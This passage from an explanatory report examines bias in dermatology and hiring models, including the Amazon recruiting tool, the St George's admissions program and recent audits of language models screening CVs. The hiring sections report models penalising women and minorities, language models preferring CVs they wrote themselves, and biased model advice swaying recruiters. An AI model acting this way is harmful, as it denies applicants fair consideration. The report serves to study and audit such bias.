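which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. On this scale, the cancer model's accuracy drops by 0.49 on unfamiliar diseases, and its gap between skin tones is 0.28. The effect of disease is still larger, but by a factor of less than two instead of about three. The comparison also depends on how extreme each test is. Kunwor and colleagues deliberately chose diseases very unlike the training data, and a milder change would presumably have done less damage. Nor could they test what happens when unfamiliar disease and dark skin occur together, which is the situation of many patients in the clinics they have in mind.

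Evidence from a system closer to ordinary practice supports the same conclusion. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, studied 2,500 cases that doctors sent to Stanford's dermatologists for advice between 2015 and 2021. According to Kunwor and colleagues, the system's errors were more closely related to the type of condition than to the patient's demographic group. The data and the system are not public, so others cannot easily check this. An October 2026 review, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describes a similar problem in a 2019 competition for skin models. The best entry's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on more varied ones, and diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard.

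The contrast in colour between a lesion and the surrounding skin may matter more than skin tone. Many diagnostic systems begin by outlining the lesion, a step called segmentation. In *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation*, Paxton, Kapo and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on two collections of dermoscopic images. They calculated the typology angle for every pixel, then compared the range of colours in the lesion with the range in the surrounding skin. A patient's overall skin tone correlated only weakly with the quality of the outline (below 0.2 on most measures). Errors were consistently larger when the lesion and the skin were similar in colour.

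This does not rule out an effect of skin tone. Most of the images showed types I and II, so the study provides little evidence about dark skin. It also measured skin tone from dermoscopic images, a method that Weir and colleagues found unreliable, and poor measurement would weaken any correlation with skin tone. Contrast also depends partly on the skin, since a dark brown mole stands out less against dark skin. A model that needs contrast could therefore still do worse for patients whose skin is darker than the skin in these collections.

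These studies are good evidence that a narrow range of diseases in the training data causes large errors, but they do not show that the effect of skin tone is small. To settle the dispute, researchers would need a collection with enough cases of the same diseases, confirmed in the same way, on every skin tone. The answer affects which images developers should collect. If unfamiliar diseases are the main problem, adding photographs of moles and melanomas on dark skin will do little to improve the diagnosis of other diseases, such as scabies.

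### How doctors compare

Doctors also tend to be less accurate on darker skin. A July 2026 review by Ding and colleagues found 16 studies that compared the accuracy of physicians or medical students on light and darker skin. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 studies, higher in 3 and not significantly different in 2. On darker skin, participants did worse with conditions including skin cancers, eczema, shingles and Lyme disease, but as well or better with tinea versicolor and tinea capitis (a fungal infection of the scalp).

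The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Thirteen of the studies used quizzes or written cases, and only three examined misdiagnosis in real clinics. All took place in North America or Europe, so they cannot show whether darker skin is inherently harder to diagnose or whether these doctors had seen too little of it. Experience may matter, since in one study students at one medical school did better on darker skin than on light skin in 2025, after the school had greatly increased the share of teaching images showing darker skin.

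The DDI study raises the same question about the mix of diseases. Its three dermatologists, deciding by majority vote, detected 84% of cancers on light skin and 40% on dark skin. Another passage of the paper gives 72% and 59%, but the reported significance test fits only the larger difference. On common diseases alone, their AUC was nearly the same for both groups, but they detected 62% of the cancers on dark skin and 93% on light skin. They also correctly judged more of the benign lesions on dark skin to be benign. Models can learn such errors through label bias, because many training labels come from dermatologists who saw only a photograph.

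Matthew Groh, who led the Fitzpatrick 17k project, later led the most detailed comparison of doctors with and without AI, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024). His team recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364, which covered 46 diseases and had nearly equal numbers of each skin type, and could suggest up to three diagnoses for each photograph. Dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19%. Both were about four percentage points less accurate on types V and VI than on types I to IV.

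The gap was much larger than average for some diseases. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis was less accurate on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea (a common, harmless rash) and 18 for eczema. For lichen planus, another inflammatory disease, they did better on dark skin. They also recommended more biopsies on dark skin for eczema and fewer for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can be fatal. Primary-care physicians who said they saw mostly or only white patients had a gap of seven percentage points, which is again consistent with a lack of experience.

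The doctors then received a suggestion from an AI system and could add it to their list. Groh and colleagues chose a system that was about equally accurate on all skin types. Some doctors received its real answers, which were right 47% of the time. Others received answers that the researchers had corrected in many cases, raising the accuracy to 84%. The suggestions improved the accuracy of both kinds of doctor by more than 33% relative to their unaided results, but widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin for primary-care physicians.

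Because the gap grew even though the advice was equally accurate on light and dark skin, the advice must have corrected a smaller share of doctors' errors on dark skin. Correcting the same share in both groups would have narrowed the gap. Suppose primary-care physicians diagnose 20% of cases correctly on light skin and 16% on dark skin, and the advice corrects 40% of their errors in each group. They would then get 52% right on light skin and 49.6% on dark skin, and the gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.4. Doctors may have been less willing to accept correct suggestions for dark skin, or less able to recognise them as correct. In both cases, a model that passes a fairness test on its own can still widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy once doctors use it.

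### DermaSensor

In January 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised DermaSensor, an AI device that primary-care physicians can use to check for skin cancer. It scans a lesion and classifies it from its optical properties. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for DermaSensor* (2024) limits it to physicians without training in skin cancer, who may use it as a second opinion on a lesion they already find suspicious, but not as a standalone diagnosis.

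In a study of more than 1,000 patients at 22 centres, the device detected 96% of 224 skin cancers, according to CancerNetwork (2024). Of the patients, 72% had skin types I to III and 28% had types IV to VI, a wider range than in most of the image collections. But type IV covers many people with light brown skin, so the device's combined result for types IV to VI may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the darkest skin. The high sensitivity came with a low specificity of 26%, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, so the device would flag about 74 of every 100 benign lesions.

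A device with so many false alarms will miss few of the cancers it scans, perhaps on skin of any colour. But its manufacturer, also called DermaSensor, says doctors should use it only on lesions they already suspect, not for screening. If a doctor does not recognise a cancer on dark skin as suspicious, they will not scan it with the device.

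## Hiring models trained on past decisions

Hiring records show whom an employer chose, so a model trained on them learns to predict that choice, which is different from predicting who would have done the job well. The records rarely contain a check equivalent to a biopsy, which can show that a dermatologist mislabelled a photograph.

### A perfect copy of unfair records

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and half of each group are qualified. The recruiters hire 80% of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody else. A developer then trains a model to predict whether the firm hired a person, using CVs that reveal each applicant's qualifications and sex.

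| Applicants | Number | Hired | Score from a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified men | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| Qualified women | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Unqualified men | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| Unqualified women | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The model gives a qualified woman half the score of an equally qualified man, yet it has learned its task perfectly. Like the earlier model trained on managers' ratings, it is well calibrated to the records it was trained on and would pass a test on records kept out of training.

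A developer who relies only on the usual test, which measures how often a model's recommendations differ from the recruiters' decisions, may choose this model over a fair one. If the developer turns the scores into recommendations with a cut-off of 50%, the model recommends all the qualified men and no women. Its recommendations differ from the recruiters' decisions for 100 men they turned down and 200 women they hired, an error rate of 15% across the 2,000 applicants. A model that recommended every qualified person would differ for 100 men and 300 women, an error rate of 20%.

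Using the scores can also make hiring less equal. If the firm fills the same 600 jobs from the top of the model's ranking, it hires all 500 qualified men before any women, so women's share of the jobs falls from a third to a sixth.

Collecting more records of this kind would not help. If the records covered 10,000 women instead of 1,000, the firm would have hired 2,000 of the 5,000 who were qualified, and their score would still be 40%.

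### An admissions program that agreed with the panel

St George's Hospital Medical School in London relied on a test of this kind. In the 1970s its vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants for interview and wrote a program to imitate them. He hoped to save time and make the choices more consistent. He wrote the rules himself, so the program did not learn as a modern model does, but he judged it by its agreement with human decisions. In 1979 the program and human assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90% to 95% of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

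The program had copied the assessors' prejudices along with their other preferences. Applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three on average. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) estimated that the school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin. The editorial, republished by the AI Incident Database, stresses that the program reflected bias already present in the system.

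Some staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces during an internal review. Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. In December 1986 two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination. The written rules were firmer evidence than assessors' private judgements could have been. Other schools may have discriminated more, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School.

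The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the application form, which would make it possible to compare acceptance rates between groups.

### Why deleting the sex field fails

Employers often hope to prevent discrimination by removing information such as the applicant's sex. In the hiring example, this would work if nothing else in the CV revealed the applicant's sex. The model would then give each qualified person a score of 60%, because the firm hired 600 of the 1,000 qualified people.

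Real CVs contain proxies. Let w be the probability that an applicant is a woman, judging from the rest of the CV. If the recruiters' decisions depended only on qualifications and sex, then

score of a qualified applicant = 0.8 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w

Suppose 30% of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's club or college. For these women w is 1, so those who are qualified score 40%, the same as if the sex field were still there. The remaining qualified applicants are 500 men and 350 women, so w is 0.41 and each of them scores 64%.

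Weaker clues can add up to the same effect. If men use the word "executed" twice as often as women, a CV containing it is twice as likely to be a man's as a woman's. That lowers w from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the score from 60% to 67%. Five such words, if they occur independently, make the odds 32 to 1 that the applicant is a man and raise the score to 79%, almost the full score for a man. The model can produce this effect without calculating w, just by learning that people who used these words were hired more often.

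A developer who deletes the word "women's" leaves all the weaker clues to gender in place. Deleting every clue to a protected trait would also remove useful information, because some clues matter for the job. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, lists features that could reveal race, including postcodes, membership of a Black student union or a Latino professional association, and the languages a person speaks. Deleting languages could remove information that a sales team may need.

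### The Amazon recruiting tool

Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's experimental tool comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). The report relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to them, Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh in 2014, which grew to about a dozen people. The team wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and pick the best from a pile of CVs. It built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. Its training data came from CVs that applicants, most of them men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

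By 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not treating male and female candidates for software and other technical jobs equally. It gave lower ratings to CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as programming in common languages. They favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

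Amazon edited the models to treat the specific terms it had found as neutral. The sources said the models might still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways. That fits the arithmetic of proxies above, but Dastin does not report any test of the edited models.

Besides being biased, Amazon's tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random, according to the sources. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) also reports that Amazon had many reasons for ending the project, including the tool's failure to find strong candidates.

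The sources and the company disagree about how much Amazon used the tool. The sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations. Nobody has shown that any particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

Later accounts simplified the story. Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, writes that the team decided it was impossible to stop the tool from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas Dastin's sources said only that there was no guarantee it wouldn't. Goodman writes that Amazon abandoned the project after a year because of the discrimination, but Dastin's sources said it ended later and partly because of poor results.

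Dastin does not report what label the models learned to predict, so the cause of the bias is uncertain. A model trained to distinguish hired applicants from rejected ones would not penalise women merely because most of the CVs came from men, which is the common explanation. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and Amazon had hired a tenth of each. CVs containing "women's" would then have led to a job as often as any others, so a model with enough data should not learn to mark them down.

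The penalty could have arisen in at least three ways. If Amazon had hired a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants, a model trained on its decisions would have learned to repeat that pattern. If the models scored CVs by their similarity to those of past applicants or employees, they would have marked down anything rare in that group, even if Amazon had treated women fairly. Goodman assumes something like this when she describes software that finds CVs similar to those of existing engineers. The penalties on two colleges could have been partly chance, since the training data for some of the 500 models may have included very few graduates of either. The Amazon case is therefore good evidence that a model can learn a penalty from a proxy, but weaker evidence that biased decisions by Amazon's recruiters were the cause.

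### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

To try to fix this, an employer could train the model on what happened after the decision, using interview results or job performance as the label. But these labels exist only for the people whom recruiters let through, which is known as the selective labels problem. In the first example, the firm turned down 300 qualified women, so it has no data on how well they would have done the job.

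Developers handle the missing results in different ways, and the choice can reverse which group a model scores higher. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Recruiters interview 200 people from group A and 50 from group B, and the firm hires 40 of the A candidates and 15 of the B candidates.

| What the model learns to predict | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether recruiters interviewed the person | 20% | 5% |
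| Whether the firm hired the person, counting everyone without an interview as a failure | 4% | 1.5% |
| Whether the firm hired the person, among those interviewed | 20% | 30% |

With either of the first two labels, the model reproduces the recruiters' preference for group A. With the last, it favours group B. If recruiters held group B to a higher standard, the few who got interviews would have been unusually strong, so the records make the group look better than it is. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) calls this bias reversal. In the paper's basic model, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more an algorithm trained on the selected cases favours that group. The paper shows that whether an algorithm reverses or inherits a bias depends on the label it is trained to predict and on how the decision-maker affects which cases enter the training data.

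Either result may be wrong for the group as a whole. The 30% figure applies to the 50 people recruiters liked best, and it may be far too high for the other 950.

### Giving uncertain applicants an interview

One way to fill the gap is to interview some of the people about whom the records contain little information. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this idea on 88,666 applications to a large American company between January 2016 and April 2019. The jobs were in areas such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without interviewing them, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

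They compared two models with the recruiters. Both predicted whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed, and both started with data on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The researchers avoided the first two labels in the table above because those labels treat a recruiter's decision as evidence of the applicant's quality.

The ordinary model chose the applicants with the best predicted chance. The exploring model added a bonus for uncertainty:

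score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of numbers that describes an applicant, x̄ is the average list, and V measures how much the training examples vary in each feature and combination of features. B is large for applicants with unusual features and shrinks as the training data includes more people like them.

Suppose the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether an applicant has a degree in theatre, and 100 of its 2,000 training examples are theatre graduates. For another theatre graduate, B is √(0.95 / 100), or 0.097, so the bonus is 0.19. For everyone else the bonus is 0.01. If both kinds of applicant have a 10% predicted chance of being hired, the theatre graduate scores 0.29 and the others 0.11. Once the training data includes 300 more theatre graduates, their bonus falls to 0.09. If they do badly in interviews, their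 predicted chance falls as well, and the model stops favouring them.

The researchers then applied both models to the 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019 in rounds of 100, retraining the models after each round. Each model chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed.

| | All applicants | Recruiters' choices | Ordinary model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic | 13.3% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
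| Asian | 58.2% | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White | 28.5% | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Hired if interviewed | unknown | 10% | 32% (estimate) | 27% (estimate) |

The ordinary model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those chosen, even though its label did not directly copy the recruiters' choices. Bias reversal evidently did not protect these applicants. They made up about 9% of interviews but under 5% of hires, so they were less likely than others to get a job after an interview. The records cannot show whether they did less well in interviews or were judged more harshly. The same model chose more women than the recruiters had, so a model can increase the selection of one underrepresented group while reducing that of another.

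The exploring model selected far more Black and Hispanic applicants, although it had no diversity target. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average than other applicants, because the bonus depends on every feature, including education and work history. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and sex from the model, it still selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. Removing these fields did not prevent greater diversity here, but the exploring model also gave unusual applicants a bonus, which an ordinary model does not.

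### How firm the estimates are

The hiring rates for the two models are estimates because the company never interviewed most of the people they chose. Li and colleagues used the choices who did get an interview to stand in for similar people who did not:

estimated hires = sum, over the model's choices who got an interview, of (1 if hired, 0 if not) / (chance that recruiters would interview such a person)

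If recruiters interviewed one in 20 people with a certain profile, each person interviewed counts as 20. This weighting fails if recruiters chose those people because of something the data left out, such as a sign of talent in the details of a CV.

This could be checked because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much more lenient than others. If screeners could see quality that was missing from the data, the strict ones should have chosen people who did better in interviews, but they did not. Among people who got an interview only because they had a lenient screener, those whom either model scored highly were more likely to get a job. In this group, people with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be Black or Hispanic, while those with high scores from the ordinary model were less likely to be.

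The result that needs the fewest assumptions uses only people the company interviewed. Li and colleagues built another model to imitate the recruiters and compared the top half of its ranking with the top half of each of the other models' rankings. Of the people favoured only by the recruiter model, 6.3% got a job, compared with 16.6% of those favoured only by the exploring model. Comparing the recruiter model with the ordinary model gave similar figures (7.5% and 16.7%).

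Because this was not a live trial, the exploring model could learn after each round only from applicants whom both it and the recruiters had chosen. Its uncertainty shrank more slowly than it would have in real use, which may have inflated the number of unusual applicants it kept choosing. The extra diversity would last only if those applicants continued to do well in interviews.

The label also depends on the company's own judgement. If its interviewers were unfair to a group, both models would learn that unfairness, and the exploring model would learn it from more people. Li and colleagues say that they measure whether the models improve the company's decisions by the company's own standards. They also had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees. These agreed somewhat better with their models' scores than with those of a model that imitated recruiters,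 but the evidence is noisy, and managers' ratings can be biased too.

### When a model improves on the recruiters it learned from

A model can sometimes correct the bias in its training records without deliberate exploration. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company trained a model on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. It labelled applicants as failures if screeners had rejected them on their CVs. This is the second label in the earlier table, and it seems likely to preserve the screeners' bias.

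Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 new applications and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company guaranteed an interview to a random half of these and left the rest to human screeners, who did not know about the model. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. Screeners on their own passed about half of the applicants the model had approved. The guarantee raised the share who got interviews by about 30 percentage points, and most of the guaranteed applicants who were not interviewed had already withdrawn.

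The experiment could then show how well the people whom only the model wanted performed:

success rate = (offer rate with guarantee − offer rate without) / (interview rate with guarantee − interview rate without)

In a group of 400, guaranteeing an interview to the candidates the model liked would have led to about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra offers, a success rate of 37%. The extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass than those whom both the model and the screeners liked, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. As employees they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured crudely by the lines of code they added and deleted. The benefit came from less conventional applicants, including women, members of racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral.

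Cowgill explains the result by the inconsistency of human screeners. Even biased screeners sometimes choose someone they would usually reject, perhaps because of their mood or because another screener got the file. These accidents add examples of how such people perform. Suppose screeners repeatedly choose between two candidates, and the stronger would pass an interview 60% of the time and the weaker 30%. If the screeners choose the stronger one in a share q of cases, a model that counts everyone else as a failure will learn these success rates:

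stronger candidate: q × 60%

weaker candidate: (1 − q) × 30%

| How often screeners choose the stronger candidate | Learned rate, stronger | Learned rate, weaker | How often the model chooses the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30% | Never |
| 25% | 15% | 22.5% | Never |
| 40% | 24% | 18% | Always |
| 50% | 30% | 15% | Always |

At 40%, the screeners are still biased, but the model has seen enough of the stronger candidate to prefer that person every time. At 25%, the model makes things worse, because the stronger candidate's chance falls from one in four to zero. In general, the model improves on the screeners only if

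q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the true pass rates of the stronger and weaker candidates. Here the threshold is one third. If the rates were 90% and 10%, it would be only a tenth, so a model needs fewer accidents to correct a more costly mistake.

When two groups are equally able, the formula gives a threshold of 50%, so any bias leads the model to favour the group that screeners preferred, as with the men and women in the first example. A model trained only on people who got an interview could do better, since it would learn the true rates of 60% and 30% as long as the records included enough people of both kinds.

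The accidents must also be unrelated to ability, and the later judgement must be reasonably fair. If screeners make exceptions only for outstanding members of a group, the data will be misleading about the rest. If interviewers recorded fewer than half of the stronger candidate's successes, that person's success rate would appear to be below 30%, and inconsistency among screeners would not correct it. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), concludes that experts may provide poor training labels if they are too consistent.

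The usual tests may not show a developer whether a model can correct the bias in past hiring decisions. If biased screeners are perfectly consistent, the model copies them exactly and fits new records well. Its predictions fit the records less well when the screeners are inconsistent enough for the model to correct them. The project with the best fit could therefore be the one where the model is least likely to reduce bias.

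The experiment gives stronger evidence that the model found good candidates than that it did so because human screeners were inconsistent. The 2020 draft states that the largest gains came from people whom screeners had judged inconsistently, but its section on the role of noise contains no results. The company used the model only to add interviews, and applicants with low scores still went to human screeners, so the experiment cannot show whom the company would have lost by letting the model reject people.

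Cowgill also warns against judging a model by its internal weights alone. A model may penalise a feature and still help the people who have it, if recruiters penalise it more. The penalties Dastin's sources described at Amazon were faults, but they do not show whether women would have fared worse with the tool than with Amazon's recruiters.

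## Language models that screen job applicants today

An employer no longer needs its own hiring records to automate screening. It can give a general-purpose language model, like those behind ChatGPT, a job advertisement and a CV, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model's developer trains it to predict the next word in a large body of text, which includes writing about men, women and ethnic groups at work. The developer then trains it on preferred answers, which may weaken or reverse the associations it learned from the text. The model's recommendations therefore need not match any employer's past decisions, and the penalties reported at Amazon are a poor guide to which applicants it will recommend.

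### How a name-swap audit works

The standard test comes from economists who study human employers. They send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name, which suggests a particular race or sex, and compare the replies. To audit a language model, researchers put each version of the CV into a prompt and compare the model's answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the largest recent audit of this kind. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made up four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

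Only the pairs with different answers affect the result. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a difference:

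χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here χ² is about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

The two candidates have the same qualifications, so differences in who applies cannot explain the gap. But names also suggest education and income, so a model may be reacting to class as well as race. Swapping names also cannot reveal bias that works through other proxies, such as a model marking down members of a women's chess club. The audit does not include a real employer, who would choose the prompt, set the cut-off and perhaps overrule the model.

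### Which names the models favour

In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find the CVs most similar to a job description. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. Most employers who use a chatbot-style model today ask it to judge applicants instead, and audits of that use have often found a preference for women.

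Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The table shows the six for which they describe both results in detail. A positive figure means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative one means it favoured Black or female names.

| Model | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | not significant | −5.80 |
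| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Of the other 13 models, seven clearly favoured Black names, two favoured them by a gap that was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and four showed no significant gap. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

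Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap that economists measured among human employers in an experiment with about 83,000 applications. However, the 1.6-point figure is adjusted for differences between employers and occupations. The unadjusted gap was 2.1 points, almost exactly the same as the model's.

They suggest that training on preferred answers first pushed models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after that training. Their contrast between generations also depends on a single model from 2023, and differences between newer models can be just as large. Llama-3.3-70B, released four months after Llama-3.1-8B, had a racial gap of only 0.16 points, which was not significant. It is also much larger, so either its size or changes in its training could explain the difference.

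### Salary estimates that favour men

A model that does not favour men for interviews may still assign them higher pay. In November 2026, Keita and colleagues reported an audit of 2,484 anonymised CVs in 24 occupational categories. They made twelve versions of each CV, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

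All five models gave men higher average salary estimates in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82% of the average for women, or about $590 to $1,690 on a salary of $60,000. It persisted across 48 ways of analysing the data. GPT-4o-mini, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated $899 more for men on average. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, no model released after 2023 significantly favoured men for an interview.

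The versions differed in more than the name. They also had titles, pronouns and stereotyped descriptions, such as "people manager" for a woman and "technical lead" for a man. To separate these effects, the researchers took 300 of the CVs and combined each sex's name, title and pronouns with each kind of description. With invented salary estimates, the comparison works like this:

| | Male-coded description | Female-coded description |
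|---|---|---|
| Man's name, title and pronouns | $62,000 | $60,900 |
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $61,300 | $60,000 |

Changing the name, title and pronouns adds $700 with one description and $900 with the other, an average of $800. Changing the description adds $1,100 or $1,300, an average of $1,200. The averages add up to the full $2,000 gap, so the name, title and pronouns account for 40% of it.

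The researchers ran this experiment with four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. The male-coded description raised the estimate in all eight cases. A man's name, title and pronouns alone raised it significantly in three of the four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one acting as the expert. Where this effect was detectable, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. The full gap overstates the effect of the applicant's apparent sex alone, because "technical lead" could reasonably suggest a better-paid job than "people manager".

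Differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model. A check casts doubt on comparisons with White applicants in particular. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group, the models correctly identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8%. For most White versions, they answered that the group could not be determined.

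### Why the audits disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of model, since results differ between models even within a single audit. The prompt also matters. Keita and colleagues cite An and colleagues (2024), who found that models favoured White over Hispanic applicants but that acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. They also cite Karvonen and Marks (2025), who found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic hiring context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. This is more than twice the largest gap that Gao and colleagues found with prompts that included little about the job beyond the firm, title, location and date. An audit that gives the model so little context may therefore seriously underestimate its preferences in actual hiring.

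Some findings conflict because researchers average over different groups. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 CVs, and it gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men. An audit that reported only an average for Black applicants could miss the penalty for Black men.

Researchers also choose different baselines. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares CVs that have a name with the same CV without one. One Gemini model scored an underqualified CV lower when it had a man's or a woman's name than when it had none, while a Claude model scored a well-qualified CV higher with either. Comparing men with women would show little or no gap in either case, even though adding a name changed the score.

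These findings show that prompt, task and baseline can each change the result, but not how much of the disagreement each explains. To find out, researchers would need to run the same models on the same CVs and vary one of these factors at a time. Keita and colleagues come closest to this, but their models include GPT-3.5 and other old or small systems. Gao and colleagues tested models from as late as April 2026, but they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the OpenAI models that use it. Neither audit shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave when they can reason about an applicant.

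### Unstable decisions behind a small gap

Names can often change a model's answer even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or 15%. The reported gap implies that it favoured the Black-named candidate in about 9% of pairs and the White-named one in about 6%. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but each could keep an applicant from getting an interview. They may depend on the particular names rather than on race.

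Bias can also pass unnoticed when one model summarises CVs and another uses the summaries to choose applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues analysed nearly a million summaries written by four models in *Bias in the Tails* (2026). When the applicant's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In simulated hiring, this made decisions less stable in both directions instead of consistently harming one group, so an audit that looks only for an average gap could miss the effect.

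Name-swap audits also miss a model's preference for its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) report an experiment in which language models preferred CVs they had written themselves to ones written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The measured preference over human-written CVs ranged from 67% to 82%. If some groups use language models less when they apply for jobs, this preference could disadvantage them whatever their names.

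### Recruiters who see the model's advice

Recruiters may follow a model's recommendations, even though employers often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment cited in *Resume-ing Control* (2026), found that biased recommendations from language models changed people's hiring decisions. A recruiter's approval therefore doesn't prove that the recruiter would have made the same choice without the model.

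*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Lists that recruiters put together by hand treated women and men more fairly than lists from automatic matching alone, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. A quick glance at a ranked list is therefore probably a weaker safeguard than an independent search.

### Mobley v. Workday

The courts have yet to decide whether a widely used screening product discriminates. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's recruiting software. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's tools and that every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*,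 2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race.

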